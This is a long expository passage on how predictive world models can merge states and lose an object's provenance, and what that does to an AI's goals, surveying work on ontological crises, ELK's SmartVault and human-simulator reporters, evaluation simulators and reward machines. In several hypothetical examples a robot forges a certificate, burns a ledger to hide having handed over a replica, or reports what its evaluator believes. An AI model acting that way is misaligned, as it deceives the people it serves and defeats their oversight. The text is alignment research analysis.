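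Both directions of the proof are short. Suppose Alice's variable is a natural latent. Each observable determines it, so it is part of what the observables have in common. Bob's variable mediates between the observables, so everything they have in common passes through it, and it must determine Alice's variable. Now suppose that Alice has the guarantee. Bob can use the first observable as his latent variable, because once you know it, it gives no further information about the second. The first observable alone must then determine Alice's variable. Bob could also have used the second observable, so that one alone must determine her variable too.

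### A certificate and a witness

Suppose that a certificate records which box holds the grandmother's ring, and that a witness remembers it. Each is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Before anyone consults them, the two boxes are equally likely and the uncertainty is one bit. After reading the certificate, the uncertainty left is

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bit,

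and it is the same after asking the witness. Given the ring's true position, the two records are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds only approximately, but Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows for that. If Bob's variable mediates exactly, the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after learning his is at most twice the redundancy error, which here is 0.16 bit. Someone who guessed the ring's position from Bob's variable would then be wrong at most 8 per cent of the time.

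The bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping them. Ten independent records of this quality would be best split into two groups of five. Reading either group would leave less than 0.0001 bit of uncertainty.

If somebody burns the certificate, the uncertainty on that side rises to one bit, because the ashes carry no information about the boxes. The bound becomes 0.08 + 1 = 1.08 bits, which guarantees nothing, since there was only one bit to know. The ashes and the witness's memory also no longer share any information, so Bob needs no variable to connect them. He can leave out the ring's origin and still agree with Alice about every observable.

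The burned ledger in the previous section fits the same pattern, with the robot's own sight of the placement as the other record.

Without the guarantee, Bob's model may still contain the variable, because the theorem shows only that some admissible model lacks it. He may have kept the origin out of habit or because he never discards information, so Alice would have to examine his model to find out.

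The guarantee also depends on where the records came from. The Pusey family had an inscription and a tradition that King Canute gave them their ox horn. If one was the source of the other, their agreement adds no evidence, because copies of a false record would also agree. A model that explains why they agree must contain the story, but it is only as reliable as the story on whether Canute gave the horn.

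### Two routes to one corner

Alice and Bob reason perfectly, and their latent variables mediate by assumption, but neither property is guaranteed in a neural network. Most large language models are *transformers*, networks that read a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols) and learn to predict the next one. Experiments are needed to determine whether this training produces anything like the predictive quotient.

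In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences of directions and trained transformers to predict the next turn. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination can continue in exactly the same ways, so a model that has learned the map should treat them alike. The *sequence compression* test measures how often it does. A companion test measures whether the model distinguishes routes that end in different places.

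A model can have high ordinary accuracy and still fail both tests. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with a thousand rows, where a move is legal unless its column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will suggest a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

The taxi models chose a legal next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time. Their compression scores, out of a perfect 1, were 0.10 after training on shortest routes, 0.05 on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and 0.50 on random walks through the city. When the researchers rebuilt a street map from the random-walk model's directions, it contained impossible streets and flyovers. The model trained on shortest routes gave valid directions 99 per cent of the time, but only 69 per cent when a random detour replaced one turn in a hundred.

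A low compression score is not evidence that a model is storing harmless extra information. The score depends only on which continuations the model allows, so a model that stored every turn and still predicted correctly would pass. The taxi models failed because their predictions differed where they should have agreed.

Networks can also make the opposite mistake and treat things as the same when their futures differ. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied transformers trained on the board game Othello. They gave every board position a random label, trained the models further on a few examples, and looked at how they labelled the rest. The models tended to group different positions that had the same legal next moves. Those positions can allow different moves later, so anyone predicting the whole game must keep them apart. Shalizi and Crutchfield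 allow such grouping for someone who forecasts only a few steps ahead. However, the experiment shows how the models generalise, so they might still represent the distinction internally.

Sometimes a model cannot retain a thing's origin because its designers leave that information out of its input. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) examines world models that predict the next screen of a phone from the current screen and the user's next action. Two users may have identical screens after copying different text to the clipboard. Pasting then has a different result for each, but a model given only the screen has to make the same prediction for both. The paper collects 800 such pairs, including cases with moved files, reordered lists and running timers. Giving the models the whole interaction history repaired only some of the failures, even though the history contained the missing fact. Stating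 that fact directly repaired most of them.

### What stays inside the network

These tests mostly measure a network's behaviour. To tell whether a network has merged two histories, researchers have to compare its internal activations for each, the numbers it computes while processing its input.

The clearest case of merging comes from recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry forward a fixed-size internal state. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained one to report whether a string of digits contained an odd or even number of 1s, which is close to what a predictor of the even process has to track. The training strings had at most ten digits. At first the network gave each string its own state, in effect memorising them. Then states began to merge, and the network suddenly became accurate on strings of every length tested, up to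 10,000 digits. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged matched on all possible future outputs.

The network merged states even though training did not reward it for saving memory. van Rossem and Saxe attribute this to the way training adjusts a network. If the network already answers one string correctly and a string with a nearby representation needs the same answer, moving the second representation towards the first quickly reduces the error. Their theory predicts that merging also requires enough data, small initial weights and long enough strings, and some redundant states did remain. On this account, "original left" and "original right" would be candidates for merging because they call for the same forecasts, but the network might never merge them.

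In transformers, by contrast, van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging in the hidden states, only in the pattern of attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability one, a standard transformer never gives two different inputs exactly the same internal state at the last token, before or after training.

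Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between the two internal states as a function of the network's weights. This function is so smooth that it must be zero either everywhere or only on a vanishingly thin set of weights. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which it isn't zero. Random starting weights miss the thin set, and ordinary training can't push the network onto it. They also compared about five billion pairs of texts and found no two with the same state. Given the internal states at every position, their algorithm recovered the original text exactly.

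An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result to the network's forecasts, which also differ for any two inputs. If one input places the original in the left box and another places it in the right, the network's activations and forecasts will differ, even if the correct forecasts are identical. The difference may be far too small to affect anything the model does, and the proof covers only text short enough for the model to take in at once. If the sentence about the boxes has dropped out of the input, the activations can't preserve what it said.

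A network can also retain information about when it learned something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a language model that went through six successive stages of additional training. Its average activations for material from each stage lay along a straight line in the order of training, and the model could use this information when asked about it. This differs from a record of where an object came from, but it shows that training can leave usable traces of history that nobody set out to preserve.

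### Beliefs in trained and untrained networks

The robot in the house with the lamps had to track how likely each hidden state was. Researchers call such a set of probabilities a *belief state* and have looked for belief states in transformers by fitting *linear probes*, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's activations.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available language models long strings of the letters F, Q and V. Each string came from one of 40 mostly new artificial processes with hidden states. Linear probes recovered the correct belief state with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the belief state than could be recovered from the next-letter probabilities. When the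 researchers replaced the belief in the last ten positions with a different one, the model's prediction moved towards what the new belief implied. Replacing it with an unrelated belief had no such effect.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a hidden variable with eight values shaped otherwise ordinary-looking text, and the trained model's activations held a noisier version of an ideal observer's beliefs about it. In *Beliefs in Feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues trained a transformer on the joint behaviour of two interacting agents. It represented its beliefs about each agent in a separate part of its activations, with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent moved the forecast about 98 per cent of the way to the one implied by the new belief.

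High probe scores, however, are weaker evidence than they look. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on a process with four hidden states until they predicted almost as well as possible. He then fitted the same probes to identical untrained networks and to a list of the last four symbols. The table gives the error of the recovered beliefs, so lower is better.

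| How clearly the symbols reveal the hidden state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Faintly | 0.00294 | 0.00293 | 0.000401 |

Training made almost no difference. Even a transformer with random weights carries information about recent symbols in its activations, and the probe can compute the belief from that information. So the probe may be doing the inference that researchers credit to the network.

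Training did make a difference in other tests. When the symbols revealed the hidden state moderately well, the trained networks gave more accurate estimates of how one hidden state follows another than the untrained ones did (error 0.221 versus 0.271). Replacing activations also changed the trained networks' forecasts in the expected direction, except when the symbols were only faintly informative.

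Balcells and colleagues shuffled the belief states as a control, but an untrained network would presumably beat that control too. They also report surprisingly high probe scores on strings whose letters depended on at most one earlier letter. Their replacement experiments are better evidence, because changing a representation can alter the forecast only if the network uses it. But these experiments don't show whether the extra belief information affects predictions beyond the next letter, which matters for records such as a ledger that somebody might open next year.

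### Training for compact states

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, explain why ordinary training need not produce belief states. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so nothing forces it to summarise the past at each step. Their method, NextLat, adds a second task, in which a small auxiliary network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current internal state and the next token. They prove that if a model does both tasks perfectly, its internal state contains everything in the history that helps predict the future.

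On the Manhattan random walks, an ordinary transformer scored 0.65 on compression after six passes through the data, compared with 0.50 after one pass in the 2024 experiment, so short training may explain some of the original failure. NextLat raised the score to 0.71 and cut the effective number of dimensions in the internal states from 160.1 to 52.7. It also raised the share of valid routes from 85 to 95 per cent when detours replaced three-quarters of the turns. Fewer dimensions need not mean better merging, since a rival method that predicts several tokens at once used 57.7 dimensions but scored only 0.64 on compression.

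NextLat's theorem ensures that the state holds enough information to predict the future, but the state may also keep information that doesn't help with prediction. Such a model could keep the ring's placement with very little difficulty, because a bit that never changes is easy to predict from one step to the next.

Other methods penalize memory directly. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (Huang, 2026) studies networks that predict their own representations of future observations, with a penalty for information they retain about the past. The penalty pushes the network towards the smallest adequate state. Huang checks that the state is still adequate by testing whether older history would improve the forecast. A network trained this way would retain the ring's placement only if doing so improved its forecasts enough to outweigh the penalty.

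Trained networks are therefore not predictive quotients by default. They may keep distinctions that prediction doesn't need, as transformers do with everything in their input, and lose some that it does need, such as the difference between two Othello boards. A designer can't conclude from a network's good forecasts that it still represents which ring is the original. A successful probe wouldn't be enough either, since one might succeed on an untrained network. The designer would have to change the part of the activations that seems to hold the ring's origin and see whether the robot reaches for the other box.

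## What merging does to the wish for the original

Suppose the designer runs that test, and no change she makes to the activations gets the robot to reach for the other box. Its model has merged "original left" with "original right". The granddaughter still scores her grandmother's ring at 10 and the replica at 2. But a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and the robot's model no longer distinguishes the two outcomes she scored.

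### A goal without its inputs

Peter de Blanc (2011) named this kind of problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He uses *ontology* to mean the model with which an agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions. An *ontological crisis* occurs when the agent replaces that model but its utility function still refers to the states of the old one. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what it is supposed to keep constant.

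Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent observes, since a new model doesn't change the agent's sensors. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers care about changes in the world. An observed signal only stands in for those changes, and the agent may tamper with it. With the rings, the signal would be useless even without tampering, because the granddaughter thanks the robot whichever ring it hands her.

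De Blanc's agent changes models because the new one is more accurate. The robot's merged model is smaller than one that remembers the placement, but it predicts no better. The robot's utility function has the same problem as the temperature agent's, but it has not learned that the old distinction was false.

### Averaging

De Blanc's solution is to translate the new model back into the old one. Each new state corresponds to one or more old states, each with some probability, and its utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities. He chooses the probabilities so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. If you translate a state into the other model, take an action there and translate the result back, you should get nearly what the first model predicts. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

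He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation his program found matched each old end with the corresponding new end, and treated the new middle position as a nearly even mixture of the two old inner ones (0.503 and 0.496). The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and the other positions got 0, so the agent still walked to the right-hand end.

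The method works in the corridor because the agent can recognise the place it wants to reach. In the ring case, the old model has two possible states after the robot hands over the ring from the left box. In one the granddaughter holds the original, and in the other she holds the replica. The merged model has a single state for both, so the translation has to assign some share p of that state to "holds the original".

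The old model is certain that an original never turns into a replica. If you translate "holds the original" into the merged model and back, you return to the right state with probability p. If you start from "holds the replica", you return to the right state with probability 1 − p. The part of de Blanc's mismatch that depends on p is a multiple of

−log p − log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p is one half. The merged state therefore has a utility of

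½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6.

Handing over the ring from the right box also scores 6, for the same reason. A robot that had forgotten the placement but kept the old utility function would still try to deliver the original. With the translated function, the robot has no preference between the rings.

De Blanc's criterion gives the two old states equal weight however likely they are. If people put the original in the left box nine times out of ten, both rings still score 6. A translation that weighted the states by their probability would score the left ring at 9.2 and the right one at 2.8, and the robot would sensibly choose the left. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and invites improvements, and this one would be easy to make. Weighting by probability would not help when the two placements are equally likely.

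Suppose the original ring is in a bank across town and the replica is in a drawer at home. If the original scores 10 and the replica scores 2, the robot should fetch the original unless the trip would lower the score by more than 8. If both score 6, it should take the replica and save the bus fare. For the same reason, it would swap an heirloom for a copy whenever the copy was cheaper to store or insure.

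As long as the robot can open a ledger that says which ring is which, an exact predictive model keeps the two situations apart. So the translated utility function gives 10 to "the ledger exists and she has the original", 2 to "the ledger exists and she has the replica", and 6, the average of the two, to "the ledger is gone". A robot that has handed over the original will protect the ledger, because losing it would lower its utility by 4, but one that has handed over the replica gains 4 by burning it. If burning the ledger is easy, the robot should also be willing to hand over the replica for any saving above 4, where before it needed a saving above 8. It need not want to deceive the granddaughter, since destroying the evidence turns a bad outcome into an average one.

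### A replica with a convincing story

De Blanc's robot starts with the right utility function, but in practice designers usually have to infer what a person wants from what she says and does. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) explains why this is hard even if the person reasons perfectly.

Wentworth starts from the idea that people's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago may want him to be living happily somewhere. Her wish is about the friend himself, even though she may never learn what happened to him. She can act only on her estimate, but she doesn't want the estimate to be cheerful and wrong. An AI that learns from her judgements has access only to the results of her estimates. If it asks her to rank pictures of possible worlds, she will put those with mass graves on the news near the bottom. The AI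 may conclude that she wants mass killings kept out of the news.

To do better, the AI would have to know what her latent variables correspond to in the world, or in its own model. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*. Trees are a fairly easy case, since looking at one tree tells you about others, and even an alien with a very different model would probably notice the pattern. Ghosts are a hopeless case, because someone may sincerely want them to be happy though none exist. The grandmother's ring is as real as a tree, but once its records are gone, knowing which ring is the original doesn't help predict anything, so a method that looks for useful patterns would miss it just as it misses ghosts.

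The merged model no longer records which ring is the original, but it still records which one the granddaughter believes she has, because her belief predicts what the robot will see and hear. If she thinks she has the original, she will wear it at weddings and tell her own daughter its story, but if she thinks she has the replica, she may leave it in a drawer.

Suppose the designer fits a utility function to the granddaughter's reports. She says 10 when she believes she has the original and 2 when she believes she has the replica.

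| Ring she has | Ring she believes she has | Score by origin | Score fitted to her reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 10 | 10 |
| Original | Replica | 10 | 2 |
| Replica | Original | 2 | 10 |
| Replica | Replica | 2 | 2 |

If she was right about every ring in the training data, the designer has only seen the first and last rows, where the two scores agree. The robot in effect chooses between the scores when it meets the other two rows. If its model contains her belief but not the ring's origin, it can only use the fitted score. By that score, a replica with a forged certificate is as good as the original with its papers, and better than the original without them. If forging a certificate is easier than a trip to the bank, the robot does best by that score to forge one.

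Showing her the robot's plans instead of the results would help, because she would certainly reject "give her the replica and say it is the original". But Wentworth points out that ranking actions works only if the person can follow what the actions will do and the actions make sense in her own picture of the world. A plan for a household robot might meet those conditions, but a plan with ten thousand steps, one of which happens to lose a certificate, probably would not.

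Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general result about this kind of training. They compare an honest agent, which gives the answer it considers most probable, with an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer its evaluator considers most probable. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training that rewards answers she approves of, and has no other preference among equally capable agents, may produce either one. If she makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the agent can learn, every sufficiently capable agent is an evaluation simulator. For example, if the granddaughter believes every certificate and some are forged, a robot earns the highest marks by repeating what the certificate says.

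The proof covers training that depends only on an agent's behaviour, not methods that look inside the network. It also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model, as happens with the merged rings. If the designer adds the variable "which box holds the original" to the merged model, with even odds, "left" and "right" both count as honest, because the definition requires only that no other answer be more probable. Even a perfectly honest robot therefore couldn't help the granddaughter find her ring.

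### Treating the value as empty

*Ontological crisis in humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) describes a hypothetical robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its utility function is about coins and other household objects. When a prankster upgrades its world model to modern particle physics, the utility function, which takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, stops with an error and the robot crashes.

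A careful programmer might prevent the crash by telling the robot to skip any part of its utility function that it can't evaluate. With the rings, this would remove the value the granddaughter places on the original's history, and the error would be harder to notice than a crash. If her 10 consists of 2 for a pretty gold ring and 8 for its having been her grandmother's, the robot skips the 8 and scores both rings at 2. If it can't separate the two parts, it may score both at zero.

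Deletion and averaging both make the robot indifferent between the rings, but they lead to different choices between a ring and something else. Suppose that in a fire the robot can save either one ring or a painting that the granddaughter scores at 5. It should save the ring only if the ring is the original. With averaging, the robot scores either ring at 6 and always saves the ring, while with deletion it always saves the painting.

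A robot that has deleted the value has no reason to devote resources to certificates, labels or old letters about the ring. If a similar system managed a family's or a museum's archive, it would delete the provenance files among the first when storage ran short. Restoring the old utility function later would not bring the information back. A system that scores people's beliefs would instead keep the files that persuade people and discard those that raise doubts, whether or not they were true.

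Wei Dai suggests that deleting a value may sometimes be the only option. Nobody has a general method for carrying values from one model to another, and he asks what is wrong with concluding that none exists. He thinks people mostly avoid the problem because they never really replace their everyday picture of persons and objects, but add some physics to it when they need it. A jeweller can know that gold is mostly empty space and still tell a customer which ring is hers, but a robot can't do the same if its designer has thrown away the old model.

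### The diamond in the vault

In the best-known version of this problem in AI safety, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that runs a high-security vault, the SmartVault, with a diamond inside. The example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The AI predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. But the AI may find a sequence that tampers with the camera or replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, so that the video looks good even though the diamond is gone.

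Christiano and colleagues argue that the AI must in some sense know about the fake, because to predict that the camera would still show a diamond after a robbery, it had to work out that the robber would leave something similar on the pedestal. They propose to train a second part of the network, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The reporter might become a *direct translator*, which puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so training on those cases may produce either.

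Like the utility function fitted to the granddaughter's reports, a human simulator puts somebody's belief in place of the fact. But the vault is easier than the merged rings, because a predictor that works out a robbery step by step has to represent the swap while it is happening, which would give a direct translator something to translate. Once the swap is over, the predictor no longer needs to represent that it took place if the fake is a perfect replica and nothing recorded the switch.

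The same difference affects a proposal in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The proposal takes two worlds with identical observations, one where the diamond is safe and one where somebody has stolen it and hacked the camera, and rewards a reporter for being sensitive to what really happened. A human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, but so does an ideal direct translator if the predictor has merged the two worlds.

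Christiano and colleagues also discuss a worst case in which the model that predicts best has no part that corresponds to "diamond". They don't regard this as hopeless, because a predictor that tracks every atom still determines where the diamond is, and people who studied it for long enough might recognise the right correspondence. With the merged rings, however, no correspondence can separate "original left" from "original right", because they are the same state of the model. Their report sets such cases aside by counting a wrong answer as a failure only if the model had the information to give the right one.

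A follow-up, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, does consider a perfect replica. Normally, the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next because its atoms are in a stable arrangement. If a robber replaces it with an atom-for-atom copy, the picture stays the same instead because somebody engineered the copy to match. ARC suggests looking for the normal reason inside the predictor and checking whether it still applies. Not having stolen the diamond could then mean that, after the robber acts, the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason.

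This comes close to what the granddaughter wants, because it depends on how the ring got here as well as on its properties. It would need refining as a test for theft, since a diamond that a jeweller removes for cleaning and then returns is also on camera for an unusual reason. The test also has to detect the swap while the predictor is still inferring it. If the predictor starts with a replica already on the pedestal, it goes through the same steps as it would for the original.

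The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is not currently working on this idea. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner", but still describes the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem. ARC now concentrates on estimating how a network will behave from its weights, without relying on samples of its behaviour. Paul Christiano has since returned to run ARC, and in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) he puts its chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10 per cent. He still expects explanations of a network's behaviour to help define goals in terms of what causes an appearance, but says ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding the explanations is probably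 the harder step.

Other researchers have made progress on getting models to report beliefs they do have. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from many of its responses, then checks how much of that belief a single direct question recovers. For the best models, the answer to one question accounts for more than 90 per cent of the inferred belief's power to predict the model's other responses. This measures whether a model's reports fit its behaviour, so it doesn't help with a belief the model has dropped. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality so that, after training, the model can behave as it would for an ideal evaluator. For a perfect replica, the ideal evaluator would have to be somebody who saw which ring went into which box, since examining the rings more closely wouldn't help.

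### How often it would matter

One reply is that merging would hardly ever happen. Real objects leave traces, people keep photographs and receipts, and few owners would destroy all this evidence, as MSCHF did. An exact predictive model distinguishes the original from the replica as long as the agent might ever come across any of it.

This is a good reply to the worry about averaging and deletion if the model is exact. It is weaker if the model's designers allow small errors. It also depends on the agent leaving the records alone, and a robot that has delivered a replica may have a reason to destroy them. The reply doesn't address substitution, which can happen without a merger. A robot can have a complete record of every ring in the house and still aim only for the granddaughter to believe she has the original, if that is what its training rewarded.

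A second reply is that people want their beliefs to be true. If you asked the granddaughter beforehand whether she would accept the replica with a convincing story, she would say no, for much the same reason that most people would refuse Nozick's experience machine. A utility function fitted to everything she says would be fitted to that answer too, so it should assign lower utility to deceiving her.

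Suppose a confident false belief about the ring costs her d points. If the robot's model represents the ring's origin, the replica with the story now scores 2 − d, and the forged certificate is a bad idea. If the model has merged the rings, the robot can't tell which beliefs are false. Convincing her that she has the original then scores

½ × 10 + ½ × (2 − d) = 6 − d/2,

and so does convincing her that she has the replica. But telling her that it doesn't know which ring she has scores 6, because she then has no confident belief to be wrong about. So her wish for true beliefs can't find her the ring, but it can make the robot admit that it doesn't know.

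### Whether the wish should change instead

Perhaps the granddaughter is the one who should adjust her values. People do revise or give up values when their picture of the world changes. Someone who has always tried to make her ancestors happy, and then concludes that they no longer exist, can stop, carry on for other reasons, or decide that honouring them never depended on their noticing.

People discussing ontological crises online have used teleportation as an example. To someone who thinks of a person as a basic, indivisible thing, teleporting a friend is completely different from scanning him and printing a copy. More advanced physics may describe the two as the same process. She could then ask why she cared about his being the same person. Perhaps she valued the fact that her dealings with him would make a difference later, so that if they arranged to have lunch, the man who turned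 up would remember arranging it. The printed man would remember, so that part of the value carries over. Parfit would approve, but Kolodny would ask whether the years she had spent with the original carry over too.

Some distinctions are empty as a matter of physics. According to quantum mechanics, exchanging two electrons leaves the same situation, not a second one that looks like it. If the granddaughter wanted the very electrons that were in the ring on her grandmother's wedding day, her wish would rest on a distinction that doesn't exist in physics, and deleting the wish would be reasonable.

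But she wants the ring whose path through space and time runs from her grandmother's hand to one of the two boxes. That path is compatible with physics, and the robot watched the last part of it. The robot's model dropped the placement because remembering it would not improve a forecast, which has no bearing on whether the placement was real or worth caring about. There may be good arguments for giving up the wish, and if the debunkers are right that it depends on a belief in essences, she might decide to. She would then be changing her mind for a reason she had heard and could have rejected, whereas compressing the robot's model would change what the robot does for her without giving her any reason.

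## Ways to keep origin in an AI's goals

A designer who wants the robot to keep looking for the grandmother's ring can change what the model must predict, give the robot a separate memory, try to run the model backwards, or keep records outside the robot.

### States that respect reward

The robot's model merged "original left" with "original right" because it had to predict only what the robot would see. The same problem occurs in other reinforcement learning tasks. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) describes an agent that moves along a corridor of five cells. It earns a reward of 1 for picking up a load at one end and another for putting it down at the other. It can see whether it is at the loading end, the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying a load.

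Nothing the agent will ever see depends on whether it is loaded, so a predictive model merges "loaded" with "unloaded". The closest reward function that the merged states allow gives 0.5 at either end, with or without a load, and the best plan for that function is to walk to one end and stay there. In tests this plan scored 9.1 on the merged model's reward function but 0.6 on the real task, where the best plan scored 4.5 and moving at random scored 1.2. Baisero and Amato found that predictive states could not represent the reward in 8 of 63 test problems, most of them from a standard collection. In the two-ring example, their approximation gives either ring a score of 6, as de Blanc's averaging did.

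*Bisimulation* avoids this by merging two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probability to each group of merged states. To find the groups, you can start by grouping states with the same rewards, then keep splitting any group whose members differ in their probabilities of reaching each group.

A robot usually has only its history to go on, so it needs the corresponding idea for histories, the *information state*. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, define it as a summary z of the history h that meets two conditions for every action a:

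1. It predicts the expected reward: E[r | h, a] = R(z, a).
2. It predicts its own next value, z′: P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | z, a).

They show that an agent acting only on an information state can do as well as one that remembers everything.

Under the first condition, the summary z must distinguish the two placements, because handing over the left ring has an expected reward of 10 after "original left" and 2 after "original right". The robot doesn't have to receive either reward as a signal. The second condition matters if the handover is a month away. Nothing the robot does today earns a reward, but next month's summary must distinguish the placements, and today's summary must predict next month's. The robot then earns 10 by keeping the one bit that the predictive model dropped. Once it has handed over a ring and has nothing more to earn, though, an information state can drop the bit too. If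 the granddaughter asks ten years later which ring she got, the robot can answer only if its reward covered such questions.

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of summary. An *observation-predictive* summary predicts reward and the next observation. A *self-predictive* summary is an information state. A *Q\*-irrelevance* summary only has to predict the total reward each action leads to if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. Each kind also counts as the next, but the reverse doesn't hold. If a robot has seen the wallpaper upstairs, an observation-predictive summary must keep the pattern to predict what the robot will see there, but an information state can drop it if no reward depends on it. If the granddaughter's 10 may arrive today or tomorrow and delay doesn't reduce the reward, a Q\*-irrelevance summary can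 also drop the day. All three must keep the ring's placement until the handover. Ni and colleagues warn that a summary that only has to predict its own next value can be useless, since a model with a single state does that perfectly.

All of this requires the designer to know the reward when she builds the model. If she thinks the granddaughter cares only about the weight of the gold, the information state will again treat the two rings as the same, and the proof that nothing is lost will apply to the wrong goal. If she fits the reward to the granddaughter's reports, the states will preserve what the granddaughter believes about the ring rather than where it came from.

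She doesn't have to be certain, however. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in ten that the granddaughter cares about origin, and that otherwise either ring is worth 10. The original then has an expected reward of 10 and the replica 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2, so an exact information state still keeps the placement. But this only works if she has thought of origin as something a person might care about. If she instead allowed for every conceivable reward, the model would have to keep everything, because for any two histories some reward function distinguishes them.

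### A memory that follows the ring

The robot could instead keep its predictive model and add a small memory for the events that matter to its goal. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to write such goals down. A *reward machine* is an automaton with a finite number of states. A *labelling function* translates what happens around the agent into events, and each event can move the machine to another state and produce a reward. To reward a robot for bringing coffee to an office, the machine needs two states. In the first, it gives no reward, and it moves to the second when the robot picks up the coffee. In the second, it gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the office.

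A machine for the rings also needs only two states, "left" and "right", for the box that holds the original:

| Event | In state "left" | In state "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody puts the original in the left box | Stay | Move to "right"'s opposite, "left" |
| Somebody puts the original in the right box | Move to "right" | Stay |
| Somebody swaps the rings | Move to "right" | Move to "left" |
| The robot hands over the left ring | Pay 10 and stop | Pay 2 and stop |
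| The robot hands over the right ring | Pay 2 and stop | Pay 10 and stop |

The machine can start in either state, because the first placement sets it correctly. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that ordinary learning methods work if the agent acts on the state of the environment and the state of the machine together, even though the reward depends on the past. If the predictive model has n states, the pair has at most 2n. A robot that acts on the pair earns 10. The machine can also speed up learning, because after each step the robot can calculate what it would have earned in the other machine state. From a practice run with the original on the left, it also learns what to do when the original is on the right.

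The labelling function has to take the robot's raw observations as input. Both placements lead the merged model to the same state, so a function that used only the model's states couldn't distinguish them.

Stating a goal can require memory even when no heirloom is involved. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagines an agent that chooses each day between work and play and discounts future play much more steeply than future work. Playing today and working every day after that scores 3.20, while working from the start scores 3.00. But the agent faces the same choice every day, so it always plays and scores 1.00. Pitis proves that, under standard assumptions about rational choice, rewards that ignore the past can't in general combine goals with different discount rates, and that remembering one extra number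 per goal is enough to fix this.

Reward machines have finitely many states, so they can't count without limit. A machine can track whether people have swapped the rings an odd or even number of times, but not which of two rings the grandmother wore on more days, unless somebody caps the count. The number of states can also grow quickly. Following one Warhol among 1,000 sheets takes 1,000 states, while following every sheet takes 1,000 factorial, a number with 2,568 digits.

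A machine also doesn't register a swap that the robot doesn't see. If there is a 70 per cent chance that somebody swapped the rings overnight, the machine still gives a reward of 10 for the ring in the original's old box, although that ring is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 on average and the other is worth 7.6. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) allows a machine to give random rewards, and proves that only their averages affect which plan is best. A designer who knew the odds could therefore write 4.4 and 7.6 into the machine.

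Corazza and colleagues also have the agent infer the machine from experience, revising its guess whenever a reward contradicts it. That wouldn't work for this robot once it was in the house, because the granddaughter thanks it whichever ring it brings, so no reward would ever contradict a machine that ignored origin. Somebody who knew where each ring had been placed would have to score the robot's practice runs or write the machine by hand.

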